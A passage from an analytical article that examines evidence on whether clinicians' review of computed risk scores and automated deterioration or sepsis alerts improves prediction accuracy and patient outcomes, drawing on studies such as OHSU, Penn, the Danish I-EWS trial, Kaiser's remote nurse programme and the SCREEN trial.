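Bad outcomes are also counted differently for patients who are admitted and patients who are sent home. An urgent procedure in hospital counts as a bad outcome, but a patient at home with the same bleed counts only if he dies or comes back. Some of the doctors' apparent foresight could therefore result from the admission itself. Alur and colleagues think this problem is much reduced because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure. That helps, but the specialist still sees only the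 patients whom the emergency doctor admitted.

The test also doesn't identify what the doctors knew. They may have noticed that a patient looked grey, read about blood thinners in the chart, or used the score's own inputs in finer detail. The score groups haemoglobin, one of the two blood tests, into broad bands, so two patients with "identical" inputs can have different haemoglobin levels. Alur and colleagues got similar findings when they defined the inputs in other ways, which makes this last explanation less likely to account for the whole effect. A hospital would still want to know which explanation is right, because a better score might replace a doctor whose advantage comes from using the chart in more detail.

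Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) later studied the same patients to see where the doctors' information was useful (*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*). At most score levels, including those just above and below the suggested cutoff for admission, the doctors' decisions helped predict outcomes among patients with the same score. The decisions also added predictive information beyond any simple decision tree built from the nine inputs and the score. But it was much harder to say which patients benefited, because a sample of 2,893 people contained 669 groups of patients with identical inputs, and most groups had only a handful of people.

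### Giving radiologists the context and the prediction separately

A reviewer usually has the computed score and her own context at the same time, so it is hard to tell which one helped. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, separated the two in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past patients. The radiologists were diagnosing from chest X-rays, not forecasting hospital stays, but they also had to combine a computed probability with facts that the software lacked.

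The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the software's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The software, an academic model called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. The history can matter a lot because a cloudy patch on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely.

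The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality. Agarwal and colleagues compared these estimates with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. Clinical history brought the estimates 4% closer to the expert standard, a small gain of roughly 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The five experts had also seen the history, so part of the gain may simply reflect that everyone had read the same notes. Still, the gain suggests that the history was useful. The radiologists' own estimates also helped to separate cases to which the software had given similar probabilities.

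The software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and their estimates moved 18% closer to its predictions, but the estimates did not improve on average. Confident predictions that an abnormality was absent helped, while uncertain predictions did harm. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been uncertain and hurt those who had been highly confident that there was no abnormality.

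Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the software too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated it as an independent second opinion, although both opinions came partly from the same X-ray. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment on how people use AI recommendations, in which participants also gave the AI too little weight.

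The nurse who reviews Mr Doyle could easily make that second mistake. Suppose she has never met him, reads his chart and puts his risk at 28%, the same as the model. About 8% of the practice's patients go into hospital in a year, so an estimate of 28% multiplies the usual odds by about 4.5. If she treats the two estimates as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by 4.5 twice and arrives at 63%. But she and the model used the same diagnoses and prescriptions, so their agreement is no reason to raise the estimate above 28%.

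Her estimate is fairly close to his true risk of 54%, but only by chance. She has counted his diabetes twice, and she would do the same for a patient who takes his insulin every day. A list of the model's inputs beside the score would help her avoid this. If she can see that the model has already counted his diabetes, she can skip that adjustment and ask him how he is getting on with the injections.

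## Does human adjustment make risk scores more accurate?

Mrs Hale's nurse had a good reason to move her into the high-risk group, but a clinic also needs to know whether its reviewers' changes make the scores more accurate overall. Two large American health systems have data on this. Clinicians at OHSU in Portland made the scores slightly more accurate, while those at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia made them less accurate.

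### A small gain at OHSU

Ricci, Sachs and colleagues, in *Risk Stratification in Primary Care* (2021), studied 47,940 adults whose risk scores OHSU's clinicians reviewed in the second half of 2018. The clinicians kept 85.7% of the software's tiers, lowered 7.5% and raised 6.8%. They changed about 6,900 in all, each by one tier. The researchers then counted emergency visits, admissions and deaths during 2019 and checked how well the software's tiers and the clinicians' tiers had predicted them.

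| Outcome in 2019 | Patients | AUC, computed | AUC, adjusted | Sensitivity of top tier, computed | Sensitivity of top tier, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit | 6,746 | 0.684 | 0.689 | 13.6% | 14.9% |
| Hospital admission | 3,403 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 15.1% | 17.2% |
| Death | 366 | 0.721 | 0.753 | 20.2% | 26.2% |

These gains are all unlikely to be due to chance, but with nearly 48,000 patients even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. For admissions, the adjusted tiers would correctly rank about 14 more pairs of patients per 1,000 than the computed tiers would. The gain would be 5 pairs for emergency visits and 32 for deaths.

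After adjustment, the top tier contained about 96 of the 366 patients who died, up from 74, and about 585 of the 3,403 who were admitted to hospital, up from 514. But sensitivity also rises when clinicians simply put more people in the top tier, and Ricci and colleagues' results table doesn't report PPV, which could rule this out. The AUC is better evidence, because moving patients up a tier at random would tend to lower it.

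Ricci and colleagues also report that 74% of the patients whose scores clinicians lowered had none of the three outcomes. The other 26% had at least one, which is higher than the rate across all patients, which cannot have been above 22%. This doesn't necessarily mean the clinicians were wrong. A score of 0 can't be lowered, so the patients whose scores they lowered were probably riskier than average to begin with. A fair test would compare them with patients who started in the same tier and stayed there.

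The comparison may overstate how much the clinicians improved the scores, because Ricci and colleagues tested the five tiers and not the underlying percentages, which the clinicians could see. Within tier 3, a doctor who raised the patients at 59% and lowered those at 20% could improve the ranking without knowing anything else about them. The original percentages might have ranked patients as well as the adjusted tiers did, or better.

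The gain in AUC was also largest for death, which the model was not built to predict, and about a sixth as large for emergency visits. A doctor may raise a frail patient's tier because they expect the patient to die within the year.

### A loss at Penn Medicine

Weissman and colleagues found that clinicians' adjustments made risk scores less accurate for both Black and white patients. They examined 463,985 scores for 94,546 Medicare patients who attended Penn's clinics between September 2017 and December 2020. The outcome was an emergency visit or hospital stay within six months of the score. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in patients' outcomes that a score accounts for.

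This study is a conference poster, and no full paper seems to have followed. The poster's written findings give the direction of the change in accuracy but not its size. The size matters because a hospital might accept a trivial loss of accuracy in return for having a nurse look at every patient, but probably not a large one.

In the poster, the middle half of the computed scores ranged from 1.4 to 3, and the middle half of the adjusted scores from 1.4 to 2. If those figures are right, clinicians lowered many of the higher scores. Patients with high scores are the most likely to be admitted to hospital, so lowering their scores without good reason would especially harm accuracy.

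### Why the results might differ

Penn's patients were older, with a median age of 71. Only 23% of OHSU's patients were 65 or over, and three-quarters had commercial insurance. At OHSU, adjustment improved the AUC more among patients aged 65 and over than in the whole group, raising it from 0.671 to 0.679 for emergency visits and from 0.663 to 0.683 for admissions. This suggests that clinicians are not better at judging younger people.

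The choice of outcome probably explains more. Penn's outcome combined emergency visits with hospital stays and left out death, the outcome for which OHSU's clinicians improved accuracy most. At OHSU, twice as many patients had an emergency visit as an admission. If Ricci and colleagues had combined the two, emergency visits would have made up most of the outcome, and the gain in AUC would probably have been about 0.01 or less. The conflict is therefore between a very small gain at OHSU and a loss of unknown size at Penn.

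The same set of changes can also raise one measure and lower the other. AUC counts every pair of patients equally, whereas R² is more sensitive to how well a score identifies patients at very high risk. If clinicians correctly reordered hundreds of fairly healthy patients but wrongly lowered the scores of a few dozen of the sickest, AUC might rise while R² fell.

OHSU's one-tier limit may have helped too, if clinicians' largest changes are also their least accurate. Penn's researchers mention no such limit. Testing this would require giving clinicians the same score under different limits.

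We can't tell whether Penn had the better score, which would have left its clinicians less to correct. Weissman and colleagues call the Penn score's performance moderate, and OHSU's AUCs were also moderate, but the teams used different measures. OHSU's broad tiers did give its clinicians an easy way to improve the ranking, and Penn's scale of 0 to 15 leaves less room for that.

Finally, treatment may have hidden some good adjustments. If a clinician raises a patient's score and a care manager then keeps the patient out of hospital, the higher score looks like a false alarm. Weissman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for this. A companion poster, *Clinical Acumen or Biased Clinicians?*, makes it a less convincing explanation for Penn's result. Crane-Droesch, Hanish and colleagues (2022) found that patients were more likely to enter Penn's care management programme if a clinician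 had ever reviewed their score, but that the size of the adjustment made no detectable difference. If raising a score did little to get a patient a care manager, care management can't have hidden much of the benefit of raising it. The doctor might still have changed a prescription or seen the patient sooner, which enrolment figures would not show.

The same problem affects OHSU's results, because OHSU used the adjusted scores to choose candidates for care management. If the care managers prevented some admissions, the clinicians' judgement was a little better than measured.

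### Adjudicated scores against Medicare's standard score

OHSU and Penn are both large academic systems. *Primary care practices' ability to predict future risk of expenditures and hospitalization* (Dorr, Ross and colleagues, 2021) examined six primary care practices in Oregon, two of them rural. Four had staff review an algorithm's score and decide whether to change it, one used an algorithm alone, and one relied on clinicians' intuition.

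The researchers compared each practice's high-risk group with the group that Medicare's standard score, Hierarchical Condition Categories (HCC), would have identified. HCC uses age, sex and diagnosis codes. The researchers set the HCC threshold to mark about as many patients as the practice had, so that neither method could achieve higher sensitivity just by marking more people. The table shows each method's sensitivity, with the practice's own score first and HCC second.

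| How the practice scored patients | Two or more emergency visits | One or more hospital stays | Costs over $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm plus adjudication (4 practices) | 40% / 37% | 36% / 44% | 37% / 46% |
| Algorithm alone (1 practice) | 14% / 17% | 10% / 16% | 7% / 22% |
| Intuition alone (1 practice) | 15% / 33% | 13% / 30% | 14% / 41% |

The adjudicated scores were slightly better than HCC at finding frequent emergency patients, though that difference could be due to chance. They were worse at finding patients who would be hospitalized or have high costs. Their PPV was also lower for both outcomes, at 30% against 37% for hospital stays and 23% against 27% for costs. A practice that wanted to predict admissions would have done better with the standard score alone.

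Yet Dorr and colleagues conclude that adjudication improved prediction, and report that sensitivity was 0.16 higher on average in practices that used it. They calculated this figure by averaging each group's difference in sensitivity from HCC over the three outcomes, then comparing the four adjudicating practices with the one that used intuition alone. Because that practice had no algorithm, the comparison may indicate how much an algorithm adds to a clinician's judgement, but a clinic that already has a score needs to know how much the clinician adds to it.

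The same calculation with the algorithm-only practice gives an advantage of about 0.03. For hospital stays alone, the adjudicating practices come out slightly behind.

Even the 0.03 may be unrelated to adjudication, because the practices had different patients and records. HCC uses the same formula everywhere, yet it identified 44% of the patients who were hospitalized at the adjudicating practices and only 16% at the algorithm-only practice. To isolate the effect of adjudication, Dorr and colleagues would have needed each practice's scores from before and after staff changed them.

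The practices may have been better at spotting risk than these figures suggest. They had to provide care management for most of the patients they rated highest, which may have kept some of those patients out of hospital. Patients whom only HCC marked as high risk were less likely to get this help. The two methods often identified different patients, and both marked only 2,613 of the 6,771 whom at least one marked as high risk.

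The sample is also small and probably unusual. The researchers approached 150 practices and got usable data from six. They had reliable outcomes for only 3,381 of the 40,342 patients those practices had scored. The practice that relied on intuition contributed 359 of the 3,381.

In a pilot at Oak Street Health, an American primary care company for people on Medicare, machine-learning models likewise predicted high costs and hospital admissions better than clinicians did, according to Better Care Playbook's *Primary Care Visit Cadence Based on Risk*. Oak Street adopted the machine-learning method but lets care teams move patients up or down a risk tier. The pilot compared the models with clinicians working without them, so it doesn't show whether those changes improve accuracy.

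Dorr and colleagues also asked staff whether their way of scoring patients was correct and whether they had confidence in it. At the more confident practices, the scores identified 25% of the high-cost patients, compared with 43% for HCC. At the less confident practices, the figures were 28% and 37%. The more confident practices also trailed HCC by a wider margin on hospital stays. On emergency visits, they did slightly worse than HCC, while the less confident practices did as well or slightly better.

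One possible reason is that staff who keep trying to improve their scores are also more aware of the scores' faults. Six practices are too few to show that confidence is a bad sign, and the paper is inconsistent about whether three or four of them were in the confident group. But a clinic should not treat its staff's confidence in a review step as evidence that the step works.

### The break-even rule

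Meehl, Dawes and Faust warned that clinicians' wrong corrections can outnumber the right ones. Suppose a model puts 20 of 1,000 patients in the wrong tier. A reviewer corrects 60% of these errors, which fixes 12, but also wrongly changes 3% of the 980 correct scores, which adds about 29 errors. Her review therefore raises the total from 20 errors to about 37.

If every error costs the same, review helps only when

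error rate × share of errors corrected > correct rate × share of correct scores spoiled.

If 2% of scores are wrong and the reviewer corrects 60% of those, review fixes 1.2% of all scores (0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012). If the reviewer also spoils 3% of the correct scores, review adds errors to about 2.9% of all scores (0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 0.029). Review would improve accuracy only if the reviewer spoiled fewer than about 1.2% of the correct scores.

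The same reviewer would be very useful with a less accurate model. If 200 of the 1,000 scores were wrong, she would fix 120 of them and spoil 24 correct ones. Because she fixes 60% of wrong scores and spoils 3% of correct ones, she breaks even when about 4.8% of the scores are wrong. A review step that helps today may therefore start to do harm after the hospital buys a better model, even if the reviewers are just as skilled.

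More simply, the rule is that more than half of the reviewer's changes must be right. In the first example, she makes 41 changes and only 12 are right. The number of scores she leaves alone doesn't matter, so we can learn little from OHSU's high rate of agreement about whether its clinicians' changes were right.

It is hard to tell whether an individual change was right. If Mr Doyle goes into hospital, that doesn't show his computed score of 28% was wrong, since 28 out of 100 patients with that score should do so. But if the nurse raises the scores of 50 patients computed at about 28%, the clinic can compare them with patients whose similar scores she left unchanged. If both groups go into hospital equally often, she is probably raising the wrong patients' scores, unless the extra care those patients received kept some of them out.

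Some errors usually do more harm than others, which can change whether the review is worthwhile. Suppose all 12 corrections are sick patients whom the model missed, and all 29 mistakes are healthy patients who get an unnecessary call from the care manager. The review is then worthwhile if missing a sick patient is more than about two and a half times as bad as making an unnecessary call, and most doctors would accept that it is. This ignores the reviewer's time and assumes the care manager has room for 41 more patients. If the 29 mistakes are instead sick patients whom the reviewer wrongly moved down, the review does more harm than good, no matter how bad it is to miss a sick patient.

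### Accuracy for Black and white patients

At OHSU, Black patients had 26% higher odds of having their scores raised than comparable white patients. Adjustment raised the AUC among Black patients from 0.704 to 0.706 for emergency visits and from 0.685 to 0.703 for admissions. The gain for admissions was about as large as for everyone else and the gain for emergency visits was smaller, but only 1,308 of the patients were Black and the differences were not statistically significant. After adjustment, the top tier included about five more of the 104 Black patients who were admitted to hospital. Only seven Black patients died, so having one more of them in the top tier raised its sensitivity for death from 57% to 71%.

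Ricci and colleagues take the results for Black patients, men and older people as a sign that clinicians were not harmfully biased. But the AUC within a group cannot show this. If doctors raised every Black patient by one tier regardless of health, the ranking among Black patients would hardly change, so the AUC for that group would hardly change either.

A better check is calibration, which means comparing the risk a score implies with how often patients actually have the outcome. Weissman and colleagues did this at Penn and found that both the computed and the adjusted scores were generally well calibrated, but tended to overestimate risk for white patients and underestimate it for Black patients. A clinician who raises Black patients' scores more often may therefore be correcting a fault in the model. Penn's clinicians raised Black patients' scores slightly more than those of white patients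 with the same computed score, but not enough to remove the underestimate.

Crane-Droesch and colleagues also found that clinicians were 1.4 percentage points less likely to review a Black patient's score, which an audit of score changes alone would have missed. Black patients were nevertheless 0.5 percentage points more likely to enter care management.

The computed score predicted outcomes less well for Black patients than for white patients. Penn's clinicians slightly narrowed that gap, but they did so by making prediction worse for both groups, and more so for white patients. For example, if R² fell from 0.12 to 0.10 for white patients and from 0.08 to 0.07 for Black patients (invented figures), the gap would shrink from 0.04 to 0.03 even though the scores had become less accurate for Black patients too.

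### Experiments that combine people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments in which people worked with AI on many other tasks. It compared each combination with the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

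This comparison is demanding because a person using AI can predict better than the person alone but still worse than the AI alone. It is the right comparison for a clinic whose software already predicts better than its staff, because that clinic could use the computed scores without adjustment.

The average also combines gains and losses. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports that human-AI combinations in the meta-analysis gained 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. Formulas have usually matched or beaten clinicians at prediction, so on this evidence we should expect adjustment to make many risk scores worse, as it did at Penn.

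Still, a nurse who knows that Mr Doyle has stopped his insulin has information that the model lacks. An experiment that gives the person and the AI the same information can't measure how much such extra knowledge helps. The radiologists who read the chest X-rays also had the clinical history, which the AI lacked, and it helped a little.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer meta-analysis, found a larger average loss of 0.35 standard deviations against the better of the two, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52. That interval overlaps with the earlier one, so combinations may not have become worse. The meta-analysis updates itself, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the results with very little human involvement. The agents may have misread some of the studies, so it would be useful for people to check a sample.

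*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that most of them reported benefits from combining people and AI, particularly in interpreting diagnostic tests. But the studies defined effectiveness in different ways and usually measured short-term performance on a task. A reported benefit may also mean only that doctors read scans better with software than without it, even if the software would have done better alone.

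People might also do better if they found out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that most did not tell participants the outcomes. Combinations of people and AI seemed to do better in the studies that did. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with better results when participants also learned the outcomes, and with worse results when they did not. The studies differed in other ways too, so being confident that feedback helps would require varying it within one experiment.

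The practice nurse gets very little feedback of this kind. If she changes a score in January and the patient goes into hospital in August, she may never connect the two. The practice could give her a yearly list of the scores she changed, showing what happened to each patient and to similar patients whose scores she didn't change.

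## Do patients fare better when someone reviews the score first?

A more accurate score helps a patient only if it changes what somebody does. If the nurse raises Mr Doyle's score but the care manager never rings him, he is no better off. Similarly, a wrong adjustment may do no harm if staff would have treated the patient the same way with either score. To find out whether review helps patients, researchers have to count deaths, transfers to intensive care and days in hospital.

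An ideal study would compare how patients fare when someone reviews a score with how they fare when the same score goes unreviewed. Most studies of hospital alerts instead compare patients whose alerts reached someone with patients who had no alerts. A large Danish trial comes closest to this ideal.

### Letting nurses adjust the score in eight Danish hospitals

Hospitals in eastern Denmark have used the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) since 2012. It gives points for abnormal vital signs, reduced consciousness and needing extra oxygen, and the total determines how soon a nurse must repeat the measurements and whether the nurse must call for help. The Individual Early Warning Score (I-EWS) is a version that lets nurses subtract up to 4 points from the total or add up to 6.

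Nielsen, Schultz and colleagues (2020), in *Adjusting Early Warning Score by clinical assessment*, set out the plan for a trial of the two scores. They expected adjustment to produce lower scores and therefore fewer measurements, and they wanted to check that this would not increase deaths. In a two-week test on eight wards, nurses had lowered 876 of 4,585 scores and raised 116. Many of the reductions may have been reasonable. For example, a patient with chronic lung disease can have a low oxygen level every day, and NEWS adds points for it each time.

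The researchers randomly assigned hospitals to start with either I-EWS or NEWS, and each hospital switched to the other score after six and a half months. During the I-EWS periods, the software warned any nurse who had neither adjusted the score nor confirmed that it was right. In the first half of the trial, nurses adjusted or confirmed the score for 95% of measurements.

*Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score* (Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial's results for 90,964 patients who stayed in hospital for more than 24 hours. Within 30 days, 4.6% of the 46,470 patients in the I-EWS group had died, compared with 4.3% of the 44,494 in the NEWS group.

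### Reading a non-inferiority result

No trial can prove that two death rates are equal. In a *non-inferiority* trial, researchers therefore test whether the new method could be worse by more than a margin they chose in advance. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference, and the new method passes if the whole interval is below the margin.

The Danish margin was 50 extra deaths per 10,000 patients (0.5 percentage points). The estimated difference was 22 extra deaths per 10,000, with an interval from 4 fewer to 48 more. I-EWS passed because the upper end of that interval was 2 deaths per 10,000 below the margin, but it would have failed with a margin of 40 per 10,000.

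Nielsen and colleagues chose a margin of 0.5 percentage points when they expected 2.9% of patients to die, so they were willing to accept a rise in deaths of about a sixth. More patients died than they expected, so the same margin is about an eighth of the NEWS death rate. Even so, a hospital with 20,000 such patients a year could have 96 more deaths a year at the upper end of the interval.

The trial doesn't show that adjustment is harmful either, since the interval includes zero. But most of the interval corresponds to more deaths, so the trial isn't evidence that nurses' adjustments save lives.

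When staff use a new method half-heartedly, it also passes a non-inferiority test more easily, because the two groups get much the same care. The 95% figure is only partly reassuring, because it includes every nurse who accepted the computed score, whether she had considered it or was just clearing a warning from the screen.

### Surgical patients and the winter

Two subgroups had more deaths with I-EWS. One was patients at hospitals that used it in autumn and winter. Nielsen and colleagues attribute this to the season, which is reasonable because those hospitals used NEWS in summer. The other hospitals used the two scores in the opposite seasons, so the seasonal effect should roughly cancel out in the overall result.

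The other subgroup was surgical patients, and the researchers advise caution in using I-EWS with them. The subgroup result could be due to chance. The trial's plan listed 17 subgroups, and even if I-EWS made no difference to anyone, 17 independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 58% chance of producing at least one false positive. But the problem may be real. A nurse might attribute a fast pulse to pain after an operation when the patient is bleeding, although the trial did not test that explanation.

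### A very small saving

Adjustment did not free a lot of nursing time. Nurses scored each patient an average of 3.10 times a day with I-EWS and 3.14 times with NEWS. Nielsen and colleagues report this as a relative reduction of 0.64% (95% CI 0.16 to 1.11). A hospital might have accepted some uncertainty about deaths if adjustment had saved much more time.

A fall from 3.14 to 3.10 is a reduction of 1.3%, about twice the reported 0.64%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because averages that round to these figures would give a reduction between about 1.0% and 1.6%. The 0.64% probably comes from a statistical model. The plan was to compare the daily scorings by linear regression, which can adjust for differences between hospitals, so its estimate can differ from the difference between the simple averages.

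Both figures are tiny. On a ward with 30 patients, nurses would take about one fewer set of measurements a day, but they would have to consider an adjustment at each of the remaining 93 sets.

The saving was surprisingly small, given that nurses in the two-week test lowered 19% of scores. One possible reason is that taking a point or two off often leaves a patient in the same band, with the same time until the next measurement. Another is that the NEWS group also had some human review. Doctors could record that a low oxygen level, for example, was normal for a particular patient, and the software then adjusted the score automatically. So the trial compared nurses' adjustments at every measurement with occasional adjustments by doctors. It didn't test either against a score that nobody may change.

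It is also unclear how much NEWS itself helps patients. The *Review of Early Warning Score in preventing sudden critical illness and death* found that few studies had tested whether such scores prevent harm in practice, and that the evidence for a benefit was limited. There is some reason to expect a benefit, since Langkjaer and colleagues cite a study from before NEWS in which nurses were unaware of half the patients with abnormal vital signs. But if NEWS saves few lives, I-EWS could also save few and still be no worse than NEWS.

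### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Results are much more encouraging for Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor, in which remote nurses screen alerts before the hospital's rapid response nurse is told of them. Every hour, software estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours, using data including vital signs, laboratory results, chronic illnesses and the length of the stay so far. A risk of 8% or more triggers an alert. The rapid response nurse has no patients of her own, so she can assess the patient and contact the doctor, who may start treatment, move the patient to intensive care, or ask for an urgent palliative care consultation.

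The software issues about one new alert a day for every 35 patients and has an AUC of 0.82. Its sensitivity is 49%, so the remote nurse gets no alert for about half of the patients who deteriorate.

Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied 19 hospitals that joined the programme at different times between August 2016 and January 2019. For the period before each hospital joined, they used old records to identify patients who would have triggered an alert. This gave them 15,487 hospital stays in which the patient reached the alert threshold with the programme running, and 28,462 in which the patient reached it without the programme. The second group included stays from the year before the first hospital joined.

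Within 30 days of the alert, 15.8% of patients in the programme had died, compared with 20.4% of those outside it. After adjustment for age, severity of illness, diagnosis, the general trend over time and several other factors, the risk of death was 16% lower in the programme (relative risk 0.84, 95% CI 0.78 to 0.90). Patients in the programme were also less likely to go to intensive care and left hospital sooner. The unadjusted death rate fell at all 19 hospitals.

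The main analysis left out the two pilot hospitals, so AHRQ is wrong to describe it as a comparison between them and the rest.

### Why the rollout can't isolate the nurse

The death rate might have fallen just as much if the remote nurses had forwarded every alert without opening a chart, because much else changed when a hospital joined. It got the hourly scores, a standard procedure for responding to them, staff training and better access to palliative care. According to AHRQ, Kaiser also decided each hospital needed the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses to provide cover day and night.

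Staggering the start dates helps separate the programme's effect from improvements that were happening everywhere at the same time. But each hospital introduced all parts of the programme at once, so staggering can't separate the effects of those parts. To do that, some hospitals would have had to send alerts straight to the rapid response nurse for a few months before the remote nurses started work.

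The two pilot hospitals had tried something similar, showing clinicians the scores on a dashboard with no remote nurse in between. But the dashboard updated only every six hours, and two hospitals are too few for a useful comparison with the other 19.

The hospitals also joined in a mostly nonrandom order. The three expected to have the most deaths and other bad outcomes went first, in random order, and practical considerations determined when the other 16 joined.

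Escobar and colleagues could not determine which part of the programme was responsible for the lower death rate. They found no clear change in treatments or vital-sign measurements that would explain it, and they could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture.

One result counts against that last possibility. Among patients who never reached the alert threshold, the programme made no detectable difference to deaths (relative risk 0.97, 95% CI 0.93 to 1.02). A general improvement in care would probably have helped them too, although fewer of them were at risk of dying, so there were fewer deaths to prevent.

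The remote nurse could also save lives by making sure that ward staff still take alerts seriously, even if she is no better than the model at predicting who will deteriorate. Escobar and colleagues describe a hospital where an automated version of NEWS sent its alerts to frontline staff. The nurses largely ignored them, and neither deaths nor intensive care admissions changed. Kaiser's ward staff might also have started ignoring alerts if they had received every one.

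### Alerts with and without a reviewer

Randomised trials of similar alerts have been less encouraging. In Bailey, Chen and colleagues (2013), *A trial of a real-time alert for clinical deterioration*, software texted the ward's nurse manager, but the trial did not find fewer deaths. Most of the alerts were false alarms. Only 15.2% of the patients who triggered one went to intensive care and 10.4% died, according to Samuel Nadler, a critical care doctor who reviewed the group's work.

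Kollef, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, sent the alerts to the hospital's rapid response team instead. This is closer to Kaiser's approach, though no remote nurse read the chart first. The trial covered 571 patients on eight wards of Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, and the software either sent their alerts to the team or hid them. Of the patients whose alerts reached the team, 17.8% went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of the others. Deaths didn't fall either, but the first group went home slightly sooner.

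The St Louis trial, with 571 patients, was too small to show that the remote nurse explains why Kaiser's programme worked and the St Louis one failed. A trial would need about 4,400 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20.4% to 17.1%, roughly the reduction implied by Kaiser's relative risk of 0.84. The St Louis trial could easily have missed an effect that large.

Longer-term figures from the same hospital suggest that Kaiser's dedicated rapid response nurses could account for much of its success. The hospital set up its own rapid response team between 2006 and 2008 and added the automated alerts in 2009. Nadler points out that deaths fell most clearly while the team was getting started. After the alerts began, calls to the team more than doubled, but deaths if anything rose slightly. These are trends in a single hospital, so other changes may explain them.

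Some hospitals have reported better outcomes after introducing automated alerts that no one reviews first. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared two ward areas of a British hospital before and after it installed a system that sent abnormal vital signs straight to the rapid response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%), a relative fall of about a fifth, slightly more than Kaiser's. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* reports faster responses and better outcomes at a hospital in Seoul after software began calling the emergency team automatically.

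Before-and-after studies like these are weak evidence, because anything else that changed at the same time could explain the results. In the British hospital, for example, more patients had orders not to attempt resuscitation in the second period, so the two groups were not quite alike. But it would be inconsistent to credit Kaiser's reviewer with the fall in deaths there while ignoring similar falls where there was no reviewer.

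*The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems* (2026), a review of alert systems that monitor ward patients continuously, also found mixed results. Of the 12 studies that measured deaths, 5 reported better survival and 7 found no significant change. Intensive care transfers fell in 10 of 13 studies. These counts give a small study as much weight as a large trial. They also combine systems that differ greatly in who receives the alert, so they are little help in judging which arrangement is best.

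### Who gets a prompt confirmation?

The TREWS sepsis system prompts the treating clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert, so it seems to offer a direct test of whether review helps patients. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they had received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had an in-hospital death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the other patients, after adjustment for how ill they were and how their illness had first appeared.

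Prompt confirmation may well have saved some patients, since sepsis is more dangerous when treatment is late. But clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, and the patients whose sepsis is easiest to recognise may also be the easiest to treat.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 600 patients have obvious sepsis and 10% of them die, while 400 have a confusing mixture of illnesses and 20% of them die. Clinicians promptly confirm the alert for 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones, but confirming it has no effect on anyone's treatment.

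| | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Total | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 480 | 160 | 640 | 80 | 12.5% |
| Not confirmed within three hours | 120 | 240 | 360 | 60 | 16.7% |

The confirmed patients have a death rate 4.2 points lower, although the confirmation did nothing for them.

The comparison could instead understate the benefit. If clinicians hurry to confirm alerts for the patients who look sickest, the confirmed group will contain more people who were likely to die.

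Statistical adjustment can remove these biases only if the record contains whatever influenced the clinician. This makes a review step unusually hard to study, because reviewers are there for what they know that isn't in the data, and when they use that knowledge, researchers can't adjust for it. If a doctor confirms an alert because the patient looks grey, no analysis of the record can compare that patient with another who looked equally grey.

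Even if prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, the benefit would come from responding quickly. The study had no group whose alerts led to treatment without a request for clinician confirmation, so it can't show whether that request helped patients or delayed their antibiotics.

### The SCREEN trial

A randomised trial prevents clinicians from choosing which patients end up in which group. SCREEN (Arabi and colleagues, 2025) randomised when each ward in five Saudi hospitals would start to see sepsis alerts. Until then, the same software ran without showing its alerts to staff. The alert was triggered if a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. When an alert was visible, nurses and doctors followed a set procedure for assessing the patient.

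The trial included 60,055 patients. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* gives these results, among others:

| Outcome | Visible alerts | Silent alerts | After adjustment, with visible alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 15% lower risk |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 14% lower risk |
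| Emergency resuscitation call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 24% higher odds |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% | 20% higher odds |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 30% higher odds |

A death rate of 3.2% with visible alerts could be an improvement on 3.1% with silent ones because more of the patients with visible alerts had COVID-19 when they were admitted (11.8%, compared with 5.2% of the others). The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and wards switched from silent to visible alerts one after another, so patients with visible alerts tended to be in hospital later.

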